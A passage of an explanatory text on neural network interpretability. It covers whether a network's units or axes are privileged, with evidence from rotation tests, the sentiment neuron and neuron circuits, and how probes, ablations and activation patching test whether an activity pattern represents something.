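| Axes | dog | cat | Distance | dog after ReLU | cat after ReLU | Distance after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| New | √2, 0 | 0, √2 | 2 | √2, 0 | 0, √2 | 2 |

In the original axes, the ReLU halves the distance between the words and shrinks the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees, but in the new axes it changes nothing. The effects of the sigmoid and tanh also depend on the axes, because they too act on each unit separately. If the next layer only multiplied and added, it could rotate the vectors back, so the choice of axes wouldn't matter.

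### Models that use only inner products

Word2vec scores a pair of words by the inner product of their vectors, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. It has two tables of vectors, one for the current word and one for words that may occur nearby. If the second table gives "barks" the vector [1, 2], then "barks" scores 3 with "dog" and −1 with "cat". Applying the same rotation to both tables leaves these scores unchanged. So do some other changes to the first table, as long as the second table is changed to compensate.

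| Change to the first table | dog | cat | barks, after compensation | Scores | Distance from dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| New axes, as above | 1.41, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 2.12, −0.71 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Add the second number to the first | 2, 1 | 0, −1 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 2.83 |

In general, we can multiply every vector x in one table by any invertible matrix M and every vector y in the other by the transposed inverse of M:

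(Mx) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀy) = xᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀy = x · y

The model makes the same predictions for every choice of M, so we can't use them to determine which columns are the real ones. Rescaling the film vectors, as Steck and colleagues did to argue against cosine similarity, is a special case of choosing M. The penalty that fixed the scale of those vectors still allows any rotation.

The last row of the table shows that even distances and angles can be arbitrary in such a model. In his lecture notes, Bau describes a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch to replace the ordinary inner product with one that corrects for how the output vectors vary together. The corrected angles are the same whichever M we pick, but they don't single out any columns.

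We can rotate the word table of Bengio and colleagues' 2003 network just as we could rescale it, so we have no reason to expect any individual column to mean something. The sigmoids prevent such a rotation in the 2013 recurrent network and in Hinton's family-tree network, which is part of why Hinton could look at unit 1 by itself and find that it represented nationality.

### Which parts of a transformer have special axes

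A representation has a privileged basis when the architecture contains operations that a rotation would alter, which encourages features to line up with the axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an earlier paper on transformer circuits. The definition distinguishes between vectors in a transformer that people often group together.

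| Vector | What the network does to it next | Privileged by the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding row or hidden state in the residual stream | Multiplies it by weight matrices, after normalising it | Hardly |
| Activations inside the feed-forward block | These come straight out of a unit-by-unit activation function | Yes |
| Output of the feed-forward block | Adds it to the residual stream | No |
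| Output of the attention block | Adds it to the residual stream | No |
| Final scores for the next token | Turns them into probabilities, with one axis per token | Yes |

Someone could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same model with different columns. We therefore learn very little about the model from finding that a word's embedding vector is spread over thousands of columns. We learn more from finding that a pattern inside the feed-forward block is spread over many units, because those units are privileged axes. Even so, units on privileged axes may make no sense to anyone, and we need experiments to find out whether trained networks put anything recognisable there.

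### Random directions and counted detectors

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues concluded that the individual units do not matter, only the space they span. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and then for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. They used a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an image classifier, and chose from images the networks had not trained on.

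The images for a single unit had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and so did the images for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that the space, rather than the individual units, contains most of the meaning.

But they judged the resemblance by eye, and the test is easy to pass. If a layer places similar images close together, the ten images furthest along any direction will often look alike. The resemblance therefore shows that the space is well organised, but its axes could still be better than other directions.

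In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the visual judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials, colours and so on, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in its top 0.5%. They divided the area where these regions overlapped the concept by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

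A threshold of 0.04 can be strict, because if a concept covers 10% of the area and the unit's region covers 0.5%, the ratio can't exceed 0.05 even when the whole region lies inside the concept. Human raters also gave the labels some support. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units they considered interpretable, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

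Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to that layer's 256 units, and the rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors. If concepts lay along most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues believed, it should have had about as many as before, perhaps for different concepts. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. The rotated layer still held the same information, because a following layer could undo the rotation and classify every image as before.

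An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the rotation on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost many detectors. For most of the concepts the paper illustrated, the best single unit also matched the concept better than the best direction from the rotated layer.

This is much better evidence than the visual comparison. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the images that score highest along a random direction can resemble one another without matching any concept on the list. But a unit that responds to something nobody labelled scores nothing, so the 80% applies only to concepts people thought of naming.

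### Special axes where theory predicts none

The image layer had a unit-by-unit activation function, so finding special axes there fits the theory. The residual stream has no such function, so it should have no special axes. A feature in a random direction would contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the stream's d coordinates. But Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream grow up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to find out why.

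They needed a test that didn't rely on a cut-off for "large", so they chose kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. For 100 coordinates, half of them 1 and half −1, the kurtosis is 1. Replacing one of each with 20 and −20 raises it to about 40. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3.

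In a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, the kurtosis was far above 3 across the layers. After a random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3, so the original axes were special. A kurtosis of 3 in the original axes would not have shown that they were ordinary, because it could also arise in a privileged basis.

Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the extreme values, because the standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each its own scale. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that does neither. The model performed equally well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more extreme.

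The researchers also considered rounding error in computer arithmetic as a cause. When they rotated the finished model's weights, its predictions barely changed, which is evidence against this explanation. They also trained two models with rotations built in. In the first, all layers computed in the same axes, but the stream between them used different ones. The extreme values appeared in the layers' axes, not the stream's. In the second, every layer had its own random axes, and the extreme values nearly vanished everywhere. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so transformers don't need special axes in the stream, even though ordinary training produces them.

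That left Adam, the method that adjusts the weights during training, which scales each weight's step separately. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a gradient of [1, 0] gives a step of [1, 0], with length 1. Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees to [0.71, 0.71] gives a step of [1, 1], with length 1.41. Training with Adam therefore depends on the axes even where the network itself doesn't.

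Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters. They disappeared when plain gradient descent, which has no such dependence, replaced Adam. I find this fairly convincing for small models. It matters for interpretation because a coordinate can stand out as a result of how the network was trained, without representing anything.

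*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) fits linear readouts, weighted sums of unit activities that predict properties of the input, such as grammatical and category labels and people's ratings of perceptual and emotional qualities. In every model tested, the readouts relied on fewer units in the original axes than under random rotations. They were fitted with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so does not itself bias the readouts towards the original axes. The difference was small in untrained models and grew with training. The alignment with individual units seems only partial, since each readout still drew on a group of them.

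### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described a well-known single unit in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units solely to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. When they used the network's final state to classify reviews as positive or negative, they found that a threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

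Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. The model wrote positive reviews when the value was 1 and mostly complaints when it was −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences.

Near-equal scores show that one unit is almost enough, but the other units may still carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the unit from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier. These are the percentages it got right on four sets of reviews.

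| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered the score by less than one percentage point on every dataset but one, where the score rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most outperformed the sentiment unit. So information about sentiment was distributed across many units, even though this one was highly selective for it.

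Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input, but the unit had been working normally while the network processed the review. In a recurrent network, its activity feeds into the other units at every step, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where a classifier can find sentiment than of which units the network needs.

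The final state seems to follow the latest words closely, so the label "sentiment" may overstate how well it captures a review's opinion of the film. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test item from the Stanford set, accuracy with all units dropped to 52.17%, compared with 89.13% when activities were averaged over the whole text.

Later language models also encode sentiment, but *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports a single direction in activation space, which can combine many units. This is weaker evidence that individual units matter than a single sentiment unit would be. Any direction becomes an axis if we rotate the space suitably, so finding one can't show that the original units are special.

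### Selective for what?

A unit can be called selective only relative to a list of things it might have responded to. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) measures a unit's saliency for a concept by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the unit's activity gives no information about whether the concept is present. Selectivity is the saliency for one concept divided by the unit's total saliency for all the concepts on the list. A unit with a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of three other diagnoses has a selectivity of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Dropping two of the other diagnoses from the list raises its selectivity to 0.75 without any change in the unit itself.

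Knauer and colleagues applied this to TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using hospital emergency records and diagnostic codes. Fewer than 1% of units were significantly salient and selective for a specific code. However, they took their vectors from the outputs of whole layers. As with the residual stream, there is less reason to expect meaningful units there than inside a feed-forward block.

Whether a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, also depends on the axes we choose for the features. *The Tangled Web They Weave* gives the example of a network that sorts points on a plane into quadrants. If the relevant features are the signs of x and y, a unit computing ReLU(x) responds to one feature and a unit computing ReLU(x + y) is polysemantic. If we describe the same points using axes turned by 45 degrees, ReLU(x + y) responds to one feature and ReLU(x) is polysemantic.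 The original axes are the obvious choice for quadrants, but we have no equally obvious choice for language.

### Circuits made of neurons

One way to avoid choosing concepts is to count the units a network needs for a task. A circuit is a set of units and connections that accounts for some behaviour. Many researchers had assumed that circuits made of individual neurons would be impractically large, and had turned to learned substitutes such as sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 feed-forward neurons.

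Their main task was choosing between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". To find the neurons responsible, they estimated how much each one contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb. They then tested the resulting circuit by holding all other feed-forward neurons at their average activity and measuring how much of the preference remained. They also held only the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should remove the preference if the circuit isn't missing anything important.

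About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, so these circuits were as compact as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had got worse results partly because they used the outputs of the feed-forward block rather than the activations inside it. With their estimation method, circuits of output coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of activations. The outputs are computed by multiplying the activations by a matrix, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the circuit sizes differ because only the activations have a privileged basis. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't a clean rotation test because the block has 3.5 times as many activations as output coordinates.

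They also asked a version of the model trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 important ones and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the activity of one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

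None of this makes the code local. One of the neurons in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un", and one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. These units help with many words, which is what Hinton and colleagues meant by distributed. Still, a few hundred neurons out of 459,000 is a long way from everything depending on everything. (The circuits leave out attention, which carries on working normally in these tests, so they are not complete explanations either.)

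If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect two separately trained models to share them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that 2,672 of the 36,864 feed-forward neurons (7%) in Pythia-160M, a small language model, match neurons in GPT-2. Setting these neurons to zero makes the model's predictions sharply worse, and does disproportionately more damage than zeroing random sets of the same size from the same layers.

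### Forcing the axes to matter

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed how models are trained instead of searching a finished model for meaningful units. They trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

A strict limit on the number of nonzero weights makes the axes matter even in the residual stream. A unit with weights [1, 0] reads one coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the weights to [0.71, 0.71], so the unit reads two. Most rotations would therefore exceed the limit, which favors putting each useful feature on a single coordinate.

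The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over a set of simple tasks, than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One model used 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies that sign to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also worked out that a circuit for counting nested brackets averages over the text, predicted that long lists would therefore cause errors, and found that they did. A confirmed prediction like this is better evidence that researchers understand a circuit than the circuit's small size alone.

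A replication on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, uses four lines of evidence from three natural-language tasks to argue that cutting the model down to a circuit may produce a tidy mechanism that the full model doesn't use. This objection concerns the circuits more than the individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

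Weight-sparse transformers show that training can produce meaningful units, but they are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Even in these models, some units in the circuits had more than one meaning when checked on ordinary training text. These results also don't show how far the neurons in ordinary models are already meaningful units.

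*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on this question. A transcoder is a learned replacement for a feed-forward block, built so that only a few of its features are active at once. Each feature can combine many neurons. Yet across 13 published transcoders, a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers were strongly aligned with single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as aligned if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one neuron's, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

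Those were also the only features that corresponded reliably to something in the original block. The others varied more between training runs and had changed less from their random starting values. This makes neurons a better starting point than most interpretability researchers assumed a few years ago, at least in late feed-forward layers. But the model also uses structure that doesn't correspond to single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski think better methods are needed to trace it.

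## How is it tested whether an activity pattern represents something?

Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment on the sentiment unit showed where a classifier can find sentiment, but not which units the network needs. Baker and colleagues separate four questions that can be confused in claims about representation. The first is whether a state carries information about something, meaning that it depends statistically on that thing. The others are whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later parts of the system could read, and whether the system actually uses it, so that changing the state changes what the system does.

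A state can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Information about the texture of a maze's walls is of little use to a rat looking for food, but it becomes useful if the rat tries to climb out. Signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could identify the object.

### Three levels, and what each leaves open

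Baker and colleagues group researchers' concepts of representation into three levels. Level 1 requires only that an activity pattern carry information, Level 2 that the information be useful or in a usable format, and Level 3 that it actually be used. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research.

Level 1 is so permissive that your heart rate counts as a representation of your excitement. It also doesn't determine what a state represents. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture. Nor can Level 1 account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right. We would say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though its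 states still depend on the scene as reliably as before.

Level 2 allows for misrepresentation by assuming a task. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, it represents "faces or face-like things" and is never wrong. But if its task is to find people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. Whether a response counts as a mistake therefore depends on which task the researcher has in mind, and Level 2 gives no way to settle a disagreement about that. It also doesn't rule out that the state has no effect on behaviour.

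At Level 3, researchers can trace a particular error to the state that caused it and distinguish misrepresentation from misuse. For example, the visual system of the person wearing prism glasses still has good information about the object's position, and the error may lie in how the rest of the brain turns this information into a reach. But showing that a state is used doesn't settle what it represents either. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, yet they still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects. Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but doesn't yet understand.

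| Requirement | Usual test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Predict the property from activity on new inputs | Whether the predictor learned the task by itself |
| Useful | Compare the information with what a task needs | Whether it is the right task |
| Usable format | Predict the property with a restricted, usually linear, reader | Whether the network reads it that way |
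| Used | Change the activity and observe the output | Whether the network works that way when left alone |

Tests for use are usually harder to carry out, at least in brains. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal, but it fits a literature in which researchers often rely on evidence that a pattern carries information when they say that the brain uses it.

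### Reading activity with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from recorded activity, leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the hidden state, A a grid of weights with one row for each possible answer, b the biases and p the probabilities of the answers. For a yes-or-no property, a single weighted sum is enough, with a positive score meaning yes.

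The three-word network from earlier has no unit that picks out the inputs whose second word is "dog". But the score

4h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 9

is positive for exactly those inputs. "Hot dog" has the pattern [2, 2, 0] and scores 1. "Guard dog" has [4, 0, 3] and also scores 1, while "guard hot", with [2, 0, 4], scores −9. The hidden layer therefore carries information about the current word in a format that a linear reader can use. (These weights were chosen by hand. A real probe learns them from some inputs and is tested on others.)

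*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced an extensive catalogue of what network activity contains. Probes also interest philosophers, because many theories of representation start from information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a network trained on the moves of a board game. Probes read from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

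### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can predict a property accurately even when the hidden states don't represent it, because the probe is itself a trained model. If the hidden states only identify each word, a large enough probe could still memorise from its training examples that "dog" is usually a noun. It could then label parts of speech accurately even if nothing in the hidden states groups nouns together.

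In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much a probe can achieve by memorising labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "cat" always a preposition. Because these labels follow no rule, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

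They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model that produces a vector for each word in context.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it can memorise random labels almost as well as it can predict real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

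Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was lower in the first layer, at 26.0, than in the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on the first layer because it makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe to memorise.

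Control tasks have a weakness, because a probe can learn random labels only if the hidden states distinguish the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was the least selective by the control-task measure and the most selective by another, and concluded that accuracy on a control task can't be attributed to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs a lot of memorised detail makes the message longer, even if its final accuracy is high.

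I think control tasks are still worth running, provided the random labels preserve the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this well with two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning will correct the model's answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. Copying succeeds more often from early positions in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect sorting is 1.

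### A probe for "red" where nothing stands for red

Even a simple, selective probe can find a property that the network doesn't seem to have as a separate feature. For example, a linear probe can detect red in the local code for coloured shapes, although Olah doubts that the code has a "red" feature.

Whether Olah is right depends on the level. At Level 2, the code represents red because a linear probe can read it out. At Level 3, the answer depends on how later units use the code. If a later unit adds up the four units for red objects and the network responds to the total, the network groups the red objects. If every later unit responds to only one object, the grouping exists only in the probe.

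A property can also be easy to read from a pattern and still account for very little of it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting the activity from the properties. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could read speech sounds from the top layers with fair accuracy, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the layers' activity. This result doesn't show that the speech sounds are unused, because a network can rely on a small part of its activity.

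When a probe is right on inputs that the network gets wrong, this does not show that the network had the answer internally but lost it before the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a network scores two possible answers [5, 3] when the first is correct and [5, 4] when the second is. It always chooses the first. A probe on the last hidden state can be right about all of the network's errors, but so can anyone who checks whether the second score is 3 or 4. The information reached the scores and was discarded only when the network chose the highest one.

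### Changing the activity during a run

Researchers test whether a network uses a state by changing that state while the network runs. They mostly do this in three ways, and each can apply to a single unit, a whole layer or a direction v of length 1.

Ablation removes something. For a direction, the new state is h − (h · v)v, which has no component left along v.

Activity swapping, usually called activation patching, copies something from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We record the activity of one component, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the recorded activity in place of its own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. To copy only what lies along a direction from run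 A into run B, we compute

h′ = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · v)v

Steering adds a chosen vector, so the new state is h + αv, where α sets the strength.

A toy network from the same paper shows how these tests differ. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activities (x, 0 and x), and outputs the sum of 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so the output always equals x. Here is what happens to each unit when x is 1.

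| Unit | Can a probe read x? | Output after setting the unit to 0 | Output after copying it from a run with x = 5 | Output after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Unit 1 carries x perfectly but has no effect on anything. Unit 2 is 0 on every input, so it carries no information. But steering Unit 2 changes the output more than steering any other unit. Successful steering therefore shows that the network would respond if the unit's value changed, but not that the unit represents anything in a normal run. Radford and colleagues had better evidence for their sentiment unit, because it predicted the sentiment of real reviews and fixing its value changed the generated text.

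### Decodable but not used

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case like unit 1 in a trained network. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each. An extra position, called the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that position.

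In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the number of objects in the image with over 90% accuracy from the state of a single object's patch. But when Huang and Chang replaced these states with states from an image with a different number of objects, the network's answer didn't change.

In the middle layers, they found the reverse. They compared an image containing objects A and B with the same image containing only A. Copying the state for A from the first image into the run on the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. A was in both images, so the state must have held something about the rest of the image. Yet probes on such patches predicted the exact count poorly. When the images had three or four objects, swaps often raised the answer, but not to the full number, which suggests that the patches held only a rough signal of the count.

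Probes could decode the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in layers near the end. Huang and Chang suggest that in earlier layers, attention was still writing new information into the token, which overwrote the change.

These patterns held across 20 pairs of images, but in only one small network with an artificial task. The result for the final patches is expected if the network reads its answer only from the CLS token, because nothing in the last layer's patches can then affect the answer. It is a clear example of information that a probe can find but the network doesn't use, though it isn't evidence that this is common.

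### Did the ablation remove the information?

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used ablation to look for unused information in small transformers they trained on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a network needs information about which unclosed bracket was opened most recently, but it doesn't strictly need the depth, which is the number of brackets still open.

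In the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67, but ablating the directions the probe used did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing position to the matching opening bracket, cut accuracy by 97 percentage points on brackets that were far apart, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4 points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the networks rely on this link, and that depth can be decoded from the networks but isn't necessary for the task.

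The result for the attention link is strong, but the result for depth is weaker because an ablation can fail to remove the copy of the information that the network uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a state that stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as [y, y]. If the probe reads the first number, ablating its direction leaves [0, y], from which a new probe can read y just as well. The ablation has no effect if the network reads the second number, even though the network needs y. If the network reads the first, its accuracy collapses, even though y is still available.

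Jiang tested for this by training a new probe after each ablation. In tasks such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd number of 1s, the new probe nearly always recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until linear probes dropped to chance or 100 directions were gone. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole series of directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The networks therefore needed information that had seemed unused when only one direction was removed.

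In one exception, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's performance to chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have stored the value in a form that no linear probe can read.

This doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues. Jiang's networks predictably needed the quantity that the probes were meant to detect, including depth in the bracket task, because they were trained to report it. Sharma and colleagues' networks had no such need. But a zero effect means little until someone has checked that the ablation removed the information, and Sharma and colleagues report further interventions in which the depth and distance directions helped steer attention to the right bracket. "Not used" is therefore too strong a description of their result, and "not needed in the form the probe read" is safer.

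The direction a probe finds may also fail to show what drives a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divides a language model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and studies a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Ablating the features closest to the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. Ablating features chosen for both their activity and their alignment with the probe changed it nearly three times as often, in 17.6% of cases. The probe was a useful starting point, but its direction didn't identify the features the model relied on.

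### An intervention that wakes a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the toy network, the hidden activities are [1, 0, 1] when x = 1 and [5, 0, 5] when x = 5. This time we copy activity from the second run into the first only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and not at all in unit 2, so copying along this direction splits the difference, adding 2 to each unit. The hidden activities become [3, 2, 1], and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

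This is the output we'd get by copying unit 3, which normally carries x to the output, but unit 3 hasn't changed. The difference between the runs came from unit 1, which is disconnected from the output. The effect came from unit 2, which is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the intervention creates a pathway that the network doesn't use by itself.

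They found a real case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that the model does this partly by using a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing to this signal.

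Makelov and colleagues then applied distributed alignment search (DAS) inside that feed-forward block and to the residual stream. DAS learns a direction along which swapping activity has the desired effect on the output. Each percentage is the amount by which a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

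| Activity swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All of it | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't reach the output. Copying the whole block had a small effect in the wrong direction. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked about equally well, so that direction is a much better candidate for the real signal. (Almost everything in the stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part ignored by the three attention heads known to read the signal.)

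Such directions should be common. The block's 3,072 units feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. I think this is the best evidence for their position, because random weights can't have learned to represent the order of names.

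### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that these are simply facts about distributed representations. Activity normally varies in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

They try to show this with unit 3 of the toy network. Raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 doesn't change the output, so part of unit 3's direction is disconnected from the output. When they remove that part and swap along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Unit 3 therefore appears to fail the test, even though everyone agrees it carries the signal.

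This figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. If we restore it to length 1, as the formula for swapping requires, the output is 5 again and unit 3 passes, but so does the "illusory" diagonal. In a network with a single output number, every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder once we remove its disconnected part, so the toy network can't show whether the test is a good one. The test did distinguish the two learned directions in GPT-2's feed-forward block, which has 768 outputs.

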